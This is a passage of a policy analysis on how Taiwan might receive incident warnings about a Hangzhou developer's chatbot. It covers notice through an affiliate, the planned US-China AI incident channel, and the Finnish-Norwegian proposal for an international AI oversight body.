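An incident report might pass if it contained only what people need to protect themselves. In the painkiller case, the affiliate could send a first notice on Tuesday with the chatbot's version, the time of the update, the kind of advice the chatbot gave and a warning to ignore that advice. By Thursday afternoon, when the 72 hours run out, it could add how many users in Taiwan were affected and confirm that the fault was fixed. The explanation of the cause could follow if Hangzhou agreed to release it.

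The developer would find this easier to defend at home if it sent the same first notice to every market where it sells the chatbot. Beijing could then treat the notice as a product recall, much as airlines could say that they had only sent China a copy of their usual flight plan. Taipei would also have to avoid presenting the filing as a political victory, which might be difficult because legislators would reasonably ask what a Chinese company had told their government.

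Few, if any, security details would reach Taipei, such as how the developer protects its model from theft, which weaknesses it has not yet fixed and where its servers are. Both Beijing and the developer would have reasons to withhold them. Taipei could learn a little by testing the public chatbot, as its security officials have tested Chinese apps, but that would not show how well the developer protects its model. If both governments trusted the same outside evaluator, it could inspect the developer's security and publish only a conclusion.

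### The American-Chinese incident channel

Governments might also pass warnings to each other. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry says the two countries' first AI dialogue, held shortly before the agreement, falls under their regular trade talks.

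Much of the channel does not exist yet. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that each country would first need its own system requiring major developers to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. As of 17 November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

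Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Afterwards, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the AI result, an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Even that understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

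Taiwan could use the channel only indirectly. The Hangzhou developer would tell a Chinese ministry, the ministry would tell Washington, and American officials would pass the warning on through their unofficial mission in Taipei. Beijing could stop the warning before it reached Washington, and would have little reason to send it, because alerting a foreign government to harm in Taiwan would be hard to reconcile with its claim that Taiwan is a domestic matter. Washington might also hesitate to forward the warning, because Beijing could treat that as a breach of trust, and Triolo says the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

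The threshold would probably exclude the painkiller case anyway. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also quoted by VOA, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Such an attack by a Chinese model could well affect Taiwan and the United States at the same time. Taipei would then be more likely to hear about it from Washington, because American officials would be passing on a warning about a threat to their own country.

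### The Finnish-Norwegian proposal

In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway issued a broader appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models reach certain levels of ability. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

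Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the appeal has 22 signatories, not including the United States or China, and that it is non-binding and creates no agency. For now, the Hangzhou developer has nowhere to send a report under it.

Taiwan is not a UN member, so it would have no automatic place in a body that UN members created. It stayed in the nuclear safeguards system through earlier agreements, but a new AI body would have no such agreements to continue. China could also refuse to join unless Taiwan was excluded.

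Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, has left open the possibility of an AI body outside the UN. He prefers one within it but does not want governments to reject the idea for that reason alone, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. He apparently had American reluctance in mind, but such a body could also admit Taiwan under a name that avoids the question of statehood. The World Trade Organization did this in 2002, when Taiwan joined as a "separate customs territory" shortly after China became a member. If an AI body did the same, the Hangzhou developer could report to it, and Taipei could read the report as a member.

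Singapore's signature may matter sooner. If Singapore began collecting incident reports to share with other signatories, the developer's affiliate there could report to its local regulator, which Beijing would find hard to criticise. Singapore could then pass urgent warnings to Taipei informally. But Taipei would depend on Singapore's goodwill and could receive the warning well after the 72 hours had passed.

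*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports a more recent pledge, made on 9 November, in which governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies promised to test their most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings about serious incidents. If the Hangzhou developer made the same promise, it could fulfil it by publishing a warning to all its users, including those in Taiwan, without addressing any government. Taipei would get the warning at the same time as everyone else but would still have no representative to question about the cause.
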